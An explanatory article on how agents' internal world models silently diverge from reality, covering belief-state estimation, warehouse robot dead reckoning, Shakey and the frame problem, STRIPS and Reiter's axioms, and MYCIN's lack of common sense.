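# Grounding and common sense in computer agents: how internal world models diverge from reality unnoticed

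## What a world model is and how it can be wrong unnoticed

A computer agent is a program, or a machine controlled by one, that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to reach a goal. Examples include a warehouse robot and a language model that edits files on somebody's computer. An agent bases its choices on a world model rather than on the surroundings directly. The world model is whatever inside the agent represents the state of its surroundings and how they change, whether programmers wrote it or the agent learned it from data. When the model is wrong, a sensor reading or an error message may contradict it, giving the agent a chance to recover. When nothing contradicts it, the agent keeps taking steps that would be sensible if the model were true.

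The survey *World Models* (2026) found no universally accepted definition of the term. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, it usually means a learned model of what each action leads to, together with a predictor of reward. Other researchers apply it to video generators that do not represent actions. The broad sense given above also includes hand-written maps and databases, because they go wrong in much the same ways as learned models.

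### The loop and the belief state

An agent repeatedly observes, updates its estimate of the state of the world, predicts what the available actions would lead to, and acts. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) sets out the mathematics of this loop for an agent that cannot see everything. Its running example is a robot in an office building where corridors look alike and the motors sometimes overshoot. The paper divides such an agent into a state estimator, which combines the last action, the newest observation and the previous estimate into a new estimate, and a policy, which picks the next action from that estimate. The policy has no other information about the building, so an error in the estimate directly affects what the robot does.

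The estimate is the belief state. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, write it as

b_t(s) = P(s_t = s | h_t)

Here t counts the steps, s is a possible state of the surroundings, and s_t is their actual state at step t. The history h_t contains every observation and action so far, and the vertical bar means "given". So b_t(s) is the probability that the surroundings are in state s, given everything the agent has seen and done. A belief state holds one such probability for every possible state, and they add up to 1.

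The smallest example in Kaelbling and colleagues' paper has four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A robot is equally likely to start on any of those three. The command "east" works nine times in ten; otherwise the robot moves west, and a robot against a wall stays put. After one "east", the predicted probabilities of the robot being on each square are 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30. The robot then observes that it is not at the goal, so the estimator sets the third probability to zero and scales the others to add to 1, which gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. A second "east", followed by the same observation, gives 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The estimator now puts the robot at the east end with a probability of about three in four, although the robot has seen only identical squares.

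This calculation depends on "east" working nine times in ten. The method assumes, as the paper states, a complete and correct model of how the world responds. Suppose the motor has worn and "east" now works only half the time. The estimator still gives the east end a probability of 0.74. With the true reliability, that probability is 0.17, and the west end is the most likely location at 0.50. The two observations were unremarkable under either assumption, so they would not have alerted anyone to the error.

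What can alert someone is the residual, the observation minus the prediction:

residual = what the sensor reports − what the world model predicted it would report

Engineers have long used residuals to find faults in machinery. IEEE's *Fault Detection* describes the residual as small and bounded while the machine is healthy. It is never exactly zero, because of noise and imperfect models, so engineers set a threshold and treat anything above it as a fault. *Chapter 4. FDI Approach*, on fault detection and isolation, explains that when the residual is below the threshold, either the system is working properly or it has a fault that the test cannot detect.

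### A robot two metres short

Suppose a warehouse robot finds its position by counting the turns of its wheels. This is a form of dead reckoning, estimating position from one's own known motion without outside reference. The wheels slip by 1 per cent, so the robot moves 99 cm for each metre they roll. When its counter reaches 200 m along a straight aisle, the robot estimates that it has travelled 200 m, but it has travelled only 198 m.

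Suppose first that the wheel counter is the robot's only instrument. The model predicts a count of 200 m and the counter reads 200 m, so the residual is 0. It would also be 0 if the wheels slipped by 10 per cent, because the prediction and the observation both come from the same wheels. *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, 2008) describes robots from Kiva Systems that carry shelving units three feet square. A two-metre error is about two units at that size, so when the robot stops and lifts the shelf above it, it drives off with the wrong one.

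A bar code on the floor at the 198 m point and a camera under the robot would expose the error. The camera reads the marker, whose position is on the robot's map, and the residual is 198 − 200 = −2 m. That would exceed any sensible threshold, so the robot resets its position. With a marker every metre, the error reaches at most about a centimetre before the next marker corrects it. The pattern of residuals also helps identify the cause, since being a centimetre short at every marker points to the wheels, while one sudden jump suggests that somebody pushed the robot.

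The 1 per cent figure is invented but modest. *Mobile Robot Positioning*, a 1997 survey by Borenstein, Everett and colleagues, reports tests in which robots drove around a square with sides of 4 m. The robots' computed finishing position was off by an average of 33 cm before calibration, about 2 per cent of the distance driven, and by 2.4 cm after it. Calibration reduces errors that repeat, such as those from unequal wheels. Slippage depends on the floor and repeats less consistently. According to the survey, robots that combine wheel counting with landmarks are likely to fail when a large slip or bump occurs, because their designers typically space the landmarks to suit the repeating errors.

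Kiva's robots did have markers to check their position against, as the company's chief scientist explained to Scientific American. ASME's *The Proving Grounds* describes a warehouse owner who considered these markers, thousands of bar-coded floor stickers that staff had to maintain, one of Kiva's flaws. If a sticker is too dirty to read, the robot goes back to dead reckoning. A misplaced sticker is worse, because the robot replaces a correct position with a false one and treats the change as a correction.

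### Errors of state, dynamics and vocabulary

A world model can be wrong about where things are, about how things change, or about what kinds of thing there are.

An error in the state is a mistake about how things are now. For example, if somebody moves a shelf overnight, a robot's map may still show it in the old place. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores through text. The task was to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the fridge, countertops, cabinets and drawers until it ran out of moves. The simulator had randomly placed the egg in the garbage can at the start. The agent's expectations were sensible for kitchens in general but wrong for this one. The agent found the egg when it was given a module it could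 query about where an egg might be.

An error in the dynamics is a mistake about what happens next. In *EvoBelief*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) imagine a chemistry agent that believes compound X is stable up to 120 °C. It heats the sample to 100 °C and the compound decomposes. The agent knew exactly what was in the flask, so its model of the state was correct. Their system stores the two kinds of knowledge separately: a record of the present situation, which it wipes after each task, and a set of tested rules about how the environment responds, which it keeps. It keeps the rules because a false one causes errors well beyond the current task. An agent that is wrong about X's stability will also ship, store and analyse it wrongly. Dynamics also include what an action leaves unchanged, and the frame problem is how to represent that without listing it all.

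The third error is in the vocabulary, the set of things the model can represent. Kaelbling and colleagues define the belief state over a fixed set of states. Anything outside that set is never assigned a probability, so no amount of evidence can make the model consider it more likely. Goods sometimes fell off the shelves in the Kiva warehouse that ASME describes. Suppose a fallen carton stops a robot whose states consist only of positions in the aisle. The estimator calculates how well each position explains being stuck, then scales the results so that they add to 1. "At the end of the aisle" explains it best and gets most of the probability. The total before scaling is the probability that the model gave to what has just happened, and a very low total means that none of the listed states fits well. This total is the only clue to the error, and scaling hides it unless the estimator checks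 it first.

One cause can produce all three errors. If the model has no entry for oil on the floor, it will underestimate slip, and its estimate of position will soon be wrong too. Even when the model has an entry, that entry may not connect to the right thing in the world. Philosophers and AI researchers call this connection grounding.

### Explicit and implicit models

Some world models are explicit, meaning that a person can read their contents, as with a map or a database of facts. Others are implicit, such as a neural network's picture of its surroundings, which lies in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A language-model agent also relies on its context, the text that the model reads before it produces each next piece of output. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) instead reserves "explicit" for models with an internal simulator that can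 run events forward. For catching mistakes, it matters more whether people can read the model. Anyone can check a map against the floor it depicts. People can also read every word of a context, but they can't tell from the text which statements the model is relying on at the moment.

Most language-model agents keep no separate belief state. They append each action and observation to a growing log, and the model has to work out the current situation from the log at every step. A capable model can do this for a simple household, though it still struggles in harder settings. The claim in *Belief-State Engine* (2026) that a log cannot do the job of a belief state, however much reasoning the model applies to it, therefore looks too strong. Luo and colleagues compared the plain log with a system that writes the belief out, checks it for contradictions (such as a microwave recorded as both open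 and closed) and steps in when the agent stops making progress. On the household tasks in ALFWorld, Qwen3.7-Plus completed 63 per cent from the log and 89 per cent with the system. GLM-5.3 completed 93 per cent from the log alone, which left little to gain. On RCA-100, where agents diagnose faults in software services, GLM-5.3 went from 32 per cent with the log to 50 per cent with the system. With Qwen3.7-Plus on RCA-100, the system used five times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the plain log.

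Even with the right observation in its log, an agent may keep a false belief. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sees a knife on a table and then goes looking for a knife. To find out what such agents believed, the researchers took 100 cases in which an agent had overlooked something, added yes-or-no questions to the log ("Is the key currently in the box?") and compared the model's scores for the two answers. Before acting, the agents favored neither answer. After acting, but before seeing the result, they held a strong and false expectation of it, which the actual result barely changed. When the researchers added a plain description of the true state, the agents answered correctly and completed more of the tasks. Because all 100 cases were known failures, the study shows that this can happen but not how often. The models that the team trained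 in its main experiments were also small.

### False beliefs and false reports

A robot that displays "200 m" when it stands at 198 may be accurately reporting a false belief. If another robot has its position right but displays an old figure because the screen has frozen, the report is false and the repair is different. These two errors are hard to tell apart in language models. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points to studies of activations which suggest that signals of the truth can exist inside a model while its output is false, so a false sentence is weak evidence of what the model believed. The yes-or-no questions in the knife study do not fully avoid this problem, because they too measure an inclination to answer, though the researchers found that the answers correlated with what the agents did. In agents that work from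 a log, a false report is also recorded there, and the model may read it as fact at the next step.

### Silent divergence

Silent divergence is an error in the world model large enough to change which action is right, while nothing the agent monitors signals it.

Applying the first half means comparing the action the agent would choose using its current model with the one it would choose if the error were corrected. If the two are the same, the error does not count, however large it is. For example, a robot that misjudges its position by two metres in an empty aisle, with nothing to fetch, does no harm. The comparison is with a corrected model rather than perfect knowledge because a sound belief can still be followed by an unlucky outcome. Kumar and colleagues use the example of a car about to change lanes with its blind spot unchecked. A model that gives a 30 per cent chance of a vehicle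 being there is not in error when there is one, and that chance is high enough to justify checking. An agent whose model gives it no chance will steer across. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) scores a belief by the probability it gives to the true state, which is a useful measure of quality but does not show whether correcting the belief would change the action.

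In the second half, an agent "monitors" a quantity if it compares the quantity with a prediction and a mismatch would change the agent's belief, stop the agent or alert a person. Receiving the data is not enough. The divergence is silent in the unmarked aisle, where the residual is zero, and just as silent if a camera records every marker to a file that no program reads.

Failures of this kind have such different mechanisms that comparing them requires a fixed set of questions: what the model recorded, what was true, what evidence was available, what happened to that evidence, and who noticed the error and when. For the robot in the unmarked aisle, the model recorded 200 m and the true figure was 198 m. The wheel counter could not have revealed the difference, and nobody had installed the camera and bar codes that could, so the robot had no evidence to mishandle. A worker at a picking station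 would probably be the first to notice. In the warehouses that Wurman and colleagues describe, workers scan every product in and out, and the scan would show an item from the wrong shelf some time after the robot had stopped in the wrong place.

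## Shakey the robot and the frame problem

The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California, developed Shakey, a wheeled robot, from 1966 to 1972. Shakey planned its actions by reasoning from a model of the rooms around it. The model was a list of logical sentences, so a person could print it and compare it with the rooms line by line. Shakey's programs changed a sentence when the robot did something that affected it, and otherwise assumed that the sentence still held. This worked well as long as nobody else moved the boxes in the rooms, but if someone did, the model could become false.

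*Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the main technical reports on the second, more capable version of the robot, which dates from 1971. The robot was a three-by-two-foot platform with a television camera, a range-finder, touch sensors called cat whiskers and a bar for pushing things. It had no arm. A stationary computer ran the programs and exchanged signals with the robot by radio. The Computer History Museum quotes the project's leader, Charles Rosen, as saying that the name came after a month of considering Greek names, when somebody pointed out that "it shakes like hell and moves around".

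The team simplified the robot's surroundings to suit its camera. They painted the boxes red, grey or white and chose floor tiles without visible markings. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) recall in *Shakey* that the team also fitted dark baseboards, which the camera could easily pick out.

### A world written as sentences

For the 1971 tests the model covered six rooms, a hallway and three boxes in 170 sentences of predicate calculus, a formal language for stating facts about objects. Typical entries were:

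- INROOM(BOX1, RCLK): box 1 is in the room with the clock.
- PUSHABLE(BOX1): the robot can push box 1.
- UNBLOCKED(DMYSCLK, RMYS): nothing blocks the door between the "mystery room" and the clock room, on the mystery room's side.
- ROOMSTATUS(RMYS, UNKNOWN): the contents of the mystery room are unknown.

The language also allowed general rules, such as the rule that an object can be at only one location at a time. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from sentences in the language, could work out facts nobody had typed in.

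The programmers deliberately left much out of the model. To keep route planning simple, they gave each object a circular outline, whatever its shape. The reports describe the vocabulary for objects as deliberately incomplete, to be extended when an experiment needed it. Almost every entry in the model was a definite statement with no probability attached, which is equivalent to assigning all the probability to a single state in Kaelbling and colleagues' four-square example. The main exceptions were physical quantities such as the robot's position and heading, which had separate entries for their probable error.

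### Why two axioms are not enough

A list like this describes one moment. To plan, a robot also needs sentences about what its actions will change. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes set out a notation for this called the situation calculus. In it, a statement is true or false in a particular situation, and each action leads from one situation to the next. They also identified a difficulty they called the frame problem.

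The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two actions, painting an object and moving it. Two effect axioms describe what they do:

Paint(x, c) makes Colour(x, c) true

Move(x, p) makes Position(x, p) true

Suppose object A is red and in the house. Somebody paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but the axioms entail only that it is in the garden.

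The axioms do not entail that A is blue after the move, because sentences entail a conclusion only if it is true in every possible world where the sentences are true. Both axioms are true in a world where everything turns green when somebody moves it. Painting A blue makes it blue there, and moving A to the garden puts it in the garden, but the move also turns A green.

Two more sentences, called frame axioms, exclude it:

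If Colour(x, c) is true before a Move, it is still true afterwards

If Position(x, p) is true before a Paint, it is still true afterwards

Writing frame axioms is easy with two actions and two properties. There are four action-property pairs. In two of them the action changes the property, and the other two need frame axioms. In general, M actions and N properties make M × N pairs. Most actions leave most properties alone, so almost all of these pairs need a frame axiom.

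Shakey's planner had eight kinds of action, and its model used about 30 kinds of statement, which makes about 240 action-statement pairs. The action descriptions include changes for about 20 of them. Covering the rest would take about 220 frame axioms, most of them as trivial as "turning the robot does not change which rooms a door connects". That total excludes axioms about other objects of the same kind, such as "pushing box 1 does not move box 2".

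### One push through the database

SRI's planner, STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), needed no frame axioms. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson, who published it in 1971, described each action to the planner with a precondition, a delete list and an add list. The precondition must be true before the action can take place. To predict the result, the program removes every sentence that matches the delete list and inserts those on the add list. It copies everything else unchanged.

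In an example that Nilsson reprinted, a robot in room R1 must fetch a box from the adjoining room, R2. STRIPS works backwards from the goal of having a box in R1, which the action PUSHTHRU can achieve. The robot has to be in R2 to push the box, so the planner searches for an action that would get it there and finds GOTHRU, which takes the robot through a door. The plan is therefore to go through door D1 and then push the box back through it.

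The definition of the pushing action is:

PUSHTHRU(b, d, r1, r2): push object b through door d from room r1 into room r2

Precondition: INROOM(b, r1), INROOM(ROBOT, r1) and CONNECTS(d, r1, r2)

Delete list: any sentence that places the robot or b in a room

Add list: INROOM(ROBOT, r2) and INROOM(b, r2)

Here b is BOX1, d is D1, r1 is R2 and r2 is R1. After the robot goes through the door, the database has six lines, and the push changes them as follows.

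| Before the push | What STRIPS does | After the push |
|---|---|---|
| INROOM(ROBOT, R2) | deletes it and adds a new line | INROOM(ROBOT, R1) |
| CONNECTS(D1, R1, R2) | copies it | CONNECTS(D1, R1, R2) |
| CONNECTS(D2, R2, R3) | copies it | CONNECTS(D2, R2, R3) |
| BOX(BOX1) | copies it | BOX(BOX1) |
| INROOM(BOX1, R2) | deletes it and adds a new line | INROOM(BOX1, R1) |
| If a door connects y to z, it connects z to y | copies it | If a door connects y to z, it connects z to y |

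The database has a sentence stating that D1 connects R1 to R2, but the push's precondition is that D1 connects R2 to R1. The theorem prover derives the second from the first using the rule in the last line.

Eight short descriptions thus replace the 220 frame axioms. This works only if the lists are complete, because anything a programmer forgets to delete stays in the model as a fact. As printed, Shakey's own operators have such a gap. The operator PUSH, which moves a box to a given point in a room, deletes the old positions of the robot and the box, along with statements about what is next to them. But it does not delete UNBLOCKED, the statement that a door is clear. If the given point is in front of a door, the box blocks the door while the model still lists it as clear, and STRIPS may plan a route through it. A separate operator, BLOCK, does update the door's status, but it is used only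 when the robot means to block the door.

The SRI team had considered this kind of side effect. In one of the reports, they proposed linking each derived statement to the basic facts it depends on, and dropping the statement when one of those facts is removed. This is straightforward for "the robot is next to box 2" but harder for "the door is clear", which depends on where every box is, including any the robot has yet to discover.

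### Changes that the robot did not make

Even perfect lists describe only what the robot's own actions do. Suppose that while Shakey is on its way to R2, somebody carries the box into R3. Shakey has run no operator that would delete INROOM(BOX1, R2), so the line stays in the model. The frame axioms would give the same result, because they also carry each fact forward from one of the robot's actions to the next.

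A slipping wheel has the same effect on the robot's position. The drive motors turned in small steps, each of which moved the rim of the wheel 1/32 of an inch. Vladimir Lieskovsky explains in an appendix on the mechanics in Nilsson's volume that the drive between motor and wheel had to be free of slippage to keep the step count accurate. A toothed belt prevented slippage there, but it couldn't stop the wheel from slipping on the floor. If the wheels slipped by 5 per cent on a 30-foot roll, the recorded position would be off by a foot and a half, but the routine that located boxes in a picture needed the position to within about a foot.

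Shakey had two main ways of coping. The first was PLANEX, the program that carried out plans. It worked from a triangle table, a format that John Munson of SRI had suggested, which shows what each step of a plan adds to the model, how long each addition survives and which later steps need it. From the table PLANEX could read off what had to be true at each point for the rest of the plan to work. For the box-fetching plan, this comes to:

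| If the model contains | PLANEX does this |
|---|---|
| the box in R1 | stops, because the goal is reached |
| the box in R2, the robot in R2, D1 connecting the rooms | pushes the box through D1 |
| the box in R2, the robot in R1, D1 connecting the rooms | sends the robot through D1 |

After every action, PLANEX looked for the satisfied row closest to the goal and carried out its step. If the robot had failed to get through the door, the third row was still the one that applied, so PLANEX had it try again. If the box was already in R1 by luck, PLANEX skipped the push. If no row applied, PLANEX returned control to STRIPS for a new plan. PLANEX could also fill in the plan's variables differently, such as by substituting another door. Kuipers and colleagues regard this ability to detect and recover from errors as critical for a robot that has to act in the real world, whereas a planner that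 only prints out its plan never encounters such errors.

However, PLANEX compared the plan with the model, and its only information about the rooms was what other programs had written in that model. If the box were in R3 without the model recording it, the second row would still be satisfied when the robot reached R2, and PLANEX would order the push. The lower-level pushing routine rolled the robot forward until a whisker touched the box, and it failed if the robot met nothing within the expected distance. The missing contact would be the residual that exposed the error. The designers relied on this, and according to Nilsson's volume, acting on wrong information would frequently expose errors in the model.

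The second way of coping applied to position. After every movement, a program increased its estimate of the error in the robot's recorded position. When the estimate exceeded what the current task could tolerate, the robot took a picture of a nearby landmark, such as a doorjamb or a corner, calculated its position from the picture, and reset both the recorded position and the error estimate. Doorjambs make good landmarks because, unlike boxes, they stay in place. The calculated angle could still be off by up to about 5 degrees. The camera and its transmitter drained the batteries, so they were normally off, and the robot needed about ten seconds to switch them on and take a picture.

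The growing number was a forecast of the error, so it increased with movement whether or not the wheels had slipped. If the team had allowed for enough slip, the robot would take a picture and correct its position in time. On an unusually slippery patch, the actual error could exceed the estimate without triggering a picture, and nothing would reveal this until the next picture or an unexpected bump. Such an undetected divergence would normally be short.

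### An unannounced box

The team designed an experiment to show the robot recovering from a surprise. Shakey's task was to block the door between the computer room and the clock room with box 2. Its plan was to cross the mystery room, enter the clock room by the connecting door and push box 2 into place. While the robot was on its way, the experimenters would put a new box in front of the door it planned to use.

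Nilsson reprints the description as written before the tests, with a note that the team later ran and filmed them. The film is presumably Stanford Research Institute's *Shakey* (1972). A reader's comment under Hackaday's *Retrotechtacular Shakey shows off robotics innovation from 1972* (2012) praises the film for putting "the agent of change in a black cape", so someone in costume apparently did the interfering on camera.

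When the box arrives, the model still lists the door as clear, although the box now blocks it. Before crossing the mystery room, Shakey photographs its path and searches the image for changes in brightness that might be an obstacle. It finds one, and so detects the error itself before touching anything. It calculates the obstacle's size and location and enters it in the model as BOX3, along with a statement that BOX3 blocks the door. It also assumes, "perhaps optimistically" in the report's words, that the new box is pushable. PLANEX then finds that the same general plan works with different doors and sends the robot round through the computer room.

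This recovery depended on the entry ROOMSTATUS(RMYS, UNKNOWN). Shakey took pictures of its path only in rooms whose contents the model listed as unknown, and the mystery room was the only one. If the experimenters had put the new box in the clock room, which the model listed as known, Shakey would have rolled into the box without taking a picture, and a whisker would have registered the contact. According to the description of the routine that handled bumps, in a known room it took a picture of a landmark and corrected the robot's recorded position. That makes sense if the map of the boxes is right, because the robot has then most likely hit something by being out of position. But in this case the error would have been in the map, so the new box would have stayed out of the model and the robot would presumably have tried the same route again. A counter that normally limited a repeated action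 to three attempts would eventually have ended the loop.

In that version of the test, a sensor would report the contradiction immediately, and the program would respond by changing the wrong entry. The program used the label "known" to interpret the bump and did not check whether the label was correct.

Taking pictures everywhere would have used time and battery power and introduced new errors. When the team first ran the program that checked for a clear path, they were surprised that at steep camera angles it picked up the texture of the floor tiles and reported obstacles that weren't there.

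### Making inertia follow from logic

STRIPS kept track of what an action left unchanged by copying lines from its old world model into the new one. Logicians wanted the same result to follow from the logical sentences alone, so that a theorem prover could reach it without a special rule about what to copy. They needed a formal version of the common sense law of inertia, which says that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary.

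Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion, so it cannot express "unless there is evidence to the contrary". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the axiom that moving an object preserves its colour has exceptions, such as moving it into a pot of paint. A person who learns about the paint drops the conclusion that the colour stayed the same, but a classical theorem prover keeps it and adds the contradictory conclusion that the colour changed.

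Researchers therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. One of them is McCarthy's circumscription. Applied to the frame problem, it treats every change as an exception to inertia. Among the possible histories that fit the facts, it discards any that has all the exceptions of another history and at least one more. In the painting example, it discards the history where A turns green in the garden because that history contains an unnecessary exception.

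In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, both at Yale, published a small example in which this goes wrong. Fred is alive when somebody loads a gun, waits, and then shoots at him. The rules say that loading makes the gun loaded and that shooting a loaded gun at Fred kills him. No rule covers waiting, so inertia should keep the gun loaded and Fred should die, but the facts also fit another history.

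| Action | Expected history | Rival history |
|---|---|---|
| Load | The gun is loaded and Fred is alive. | The gun is loaded and Fred is alive. |
| Wait | Nothing changes. | The gun becomes unloaded. |
| Shoot | Fred dies. | Nothing changes. |
| Exception to inertia | Fred's being alive ends at the shot. | The gun's being loaded ends during the wait. |

The rival history breaks no rule, because the second rule covers only loaded guns and this gun is empty by the time of the shot. Each history has one exception that the other lacks, so circumscription discards neither. It supports only the conclusion that either Fred died or the gun somehow became unloaded. The logic treats the two exceptions alike, although only one has a cause.

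One repair was to prefer histories in which exceptions happen as late as possible. This favors the expected history, where the exception comes at the shot, over the rival, where it comes during the wait. But the rule fails when the change happens out of sight. In an example Henry Kautz gave in 1986, somebody parks a car, goes away and returns to find it gone. The rule implies that the thief took the car just before the owner came back, but the owner has no reason to favor that moment over any other.

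Raymond Reiter's solution, which he published in 1991, stays within classical logic. It uses one successor state axiom for each property. The axiom gives the complete conditions under which the property holds after an action. Writing do(a, s) for the situation that results from doing action a in situation s, the axiom for colour is:

Colour(x, c, do(a, s)) if and only if

a = Paint(x, c), or

Colour(x, c, s) and there is no other colour d for which a = Paint(x, d)

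In words, an object has a colour after an action if the action painted it that colour, or if it already had that colour and the action did not paint it another one. In the example, A is blue after Paint(A, Blue) by the first condition. It stays blue after Move(A, Garden) by the second, because moving is not painting. This last step requires further axioms stating that differently named actions are different.

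The Yale problem disappears as well. Its two axioms can be written:

Loaded(do(a, s)) if and only if a = Load, or Loaded(s) and a is not Shoot

Alive(do(a, s)) if and only if Alive(s) and it is not the case that a = Shoot and Loaded(s)

Waiting is neither loading nor shooting, so the gun stays loaded and the shot kills Fred. The rival history now contradicts the first axiom, under which only shooting can unload the gun. (In this version a shot empties the gun.) Shakey's 30 or so kinds of statement would also need fewer axioms, about 30 instead of about 20 effect axioms and 220 frame axioms, although an axiom gets longer as more actions affect its property.

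### What "largely solved" covers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as largely solved, even for much harder cases than Fred's, such as those involving simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects like the blocked door. This assessment does not cover the wider question that philosophers also call the frame problem, which is how an agent tells which of its beliefs an event makes relevant.

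The solved problem is one of deduction, working out what follows from a description of a situation and of what actions do. Solving it does not ensure that the description is true. The "if and only if" in a successor state axiom is a strong claim that nothing except the listed actions ever changes the property. For colour, this rules out changes caused by sunlight or rain. Reiter's method is concise because it relies on this claim, much as STRIPS is concise because it copies every line that no list mentions.

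A successor state axiom would still give the wrong location for the box that somebody carried into R3. Under the axiom, the box changes rooms only when the robot pushes it. The robot has not pushed it, so the robot deduces that the box is in R2. The deduction is valid, and further reasoning from the same sentences cannot show that its conclusion is false. A programmer could make the axiom true by adding an action for people carrying boxes. To apply it, though, the robot would need to find out that somebody had carried this box, either from a camera picture or by not bumping into the box where it expected to.

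## MYCIN, Cyc and missing common sense

Stanford University researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It was an expert system, a program that holds a specialist's knowledge of one narrow subject. MYCIN's designers relied on the doctor at the keyboard to know everything about illness that they had left out. They could not make patients fit the program's model, the way Shakey's designers could paint the boxes and choose the floor tiles to make the rooms fit the robot's model.

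### Reasoning backwards from the organism

The doctor typed single words or stock phrases in answer to MYCIN's questions. The program stored each fact as an object, an attribute and a value, with a certainty factor between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). In an example from van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, an organism is probably Pseudomonas (0.8) but might be E. coli (0.15). MYCIN drew further conclusions with if-then rules, of which it eventually had about 500. Rule 36 amounts to this:

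If the organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test), has the shape of a rod and lives without oxygen,

then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is Bacteroides.

MYCIN multiplied the certainty of a rule's least certain condition by the rule's own certainty factor. If the stain and the shape were certain but the third condition had a certainty of 0.5, the rule supported Bacteroides at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

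Like STRIPS, MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To answer a question, it found the rules whose conclusions were relevant, looked for the facts those rules needed, and asked the doctor for any that no rule could supply. In one sample consultation, MYCIN asks whether anyone added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, to a blood culture. A doctor who types WHY three times gets the chain of reasons. MYCIN uses the doctor's answer to help decide whether the organism is a contaminant. If it isn't, there is probably significant disease, in which case the organism requires therapy.

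MYCIN then used other rules to choose among drugs. *Details of the Consultation System* reproduces one that excludes five antibiotics, including erythromycin and vancomycin, when the patient has meningitis. The rule contains no reason for excluding them. The specialists who supplied such rules had thought about what each drug does inside a patient, but they passed on only their conclusions.

### Two weeks of tetracycline

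*Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) reports that when doctors used MYCIN as intended, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease. The paper also reports that when MYCIN is told a patient has cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before the course ended. The example was a demonstration of the program's limits, not a hospital case, and intestinal infections were outside the field MYCIN was built for.

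In the part of his lecture on *Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy points out that cholera kills through loss of fluid, which continues while the antibiotic is working. Whether the patient lives depends on whether the antibiotic works before the fluid loss kills him. MYCIN represented neither process. Its entities were bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. McCarthy notes that illness and death were missing, and that even patients were not really included. Van Melle's examples have an entry for PATIENT-298, but it only holds answers about the patient, such as whether he has burns. No rule compares two patients or works out what will happen to one. A user who typed that the patient was dead got the reply "unrecognized response".

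This is an error in the vocabulary, and it meets both halves of the definition of silent divergence. A model that included fluid loss would have led to a different recommendation, to replace the fluid. The program also could not detect the mistake, because MYCIN made no prognosis and there can be no residual without a prediction. A report that the patient was getting worse would not have contradicted any of MYCIN's conclusions.

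MYCIN signalled some gaps in its knowledge. Scientists came to understand the bacteria behind Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, so a doctor who entered them got "unrecognized response". Cholera was more dangerous because MYCIN recognised the name and produced a recommendation without enough information to make it a good one.

The remaining safeguard was the doctor, who would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment. Nobody had put MYCIN into routine use, and experts gave McCarthy conflicting answers when he asked whether it would be appropriate to sell it to doctors. Some thought it would be fine if somebody kept the database current. Others considered it unusable outside experiments because it had no information about its own limitations.

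A programmer could add a rule about cholera and fluids, but McCarthy doubted that such rules could ever represent common sense. His example is that colliding objects often make a noise. A person can use this fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, to explain a noise or to explain a silence. A MYCIN-style rule ties the fact to one procedure, so each new use needs another rule.

### Dreyfus's regress

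The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued almost twenty years earlier that more rules would not help. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, compared AI researchers' predictions with their results. Dreyfus expanded the argument in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*.

Dreyfus argued that a strong chess player notices a promising part of the board without searching through the alternatives. Many researchers assumed that the player must be searching unconsciously. Dreyfus compared the player's skill to a chemical solution settling into equilibrium. A computer can calculate the result by solving equations one step at a time, but the chemicals don't go through those steps. In the same way, a program that reproduces a skilled person's choices doesn't prove that the person was following rules.

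That leaves open whether a program could match people by methods of its own, a question Dreyfus considered using the example of betting on horses. A bettor usually looks at a horse's age, its jockey and its past performance. Dreyfus allowed that a machine using only those facts might do better than the average handicapper. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner, and the list of things that might matter is endless. A machine that examined all of them would never finish calculating, and one that left some out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person.

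A second program that picks out the relevant facts for the first would need its own way of telling what is essential. That would require a third program, and so on, unless a programmer supplies the answer. In the 1992 edition of the book, Dreyfus restated this regress in terms of contexts. Diarrhoea is a clue to the organism during diagnosis, but an emergency when the task is keeping the patient alive. To respond correctly, a program has to recognise which situation it is in. It can do that only from the situation's relevant features, and which features are relevant depends on some wider situation.

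According to Dreyfus, people escape the endless calculation because they hold countless facts at the fringes of consciousness without examining them one by one. He thought they escape the regress of programs because they start from a vague sense that something is unsatisfactory, and often learn what they needed only when they find an action that relieves it. He described these abilities without explaining how they work. The racing example also proves less than he wanted, since most bettors would miss the goldenrod allergy too.

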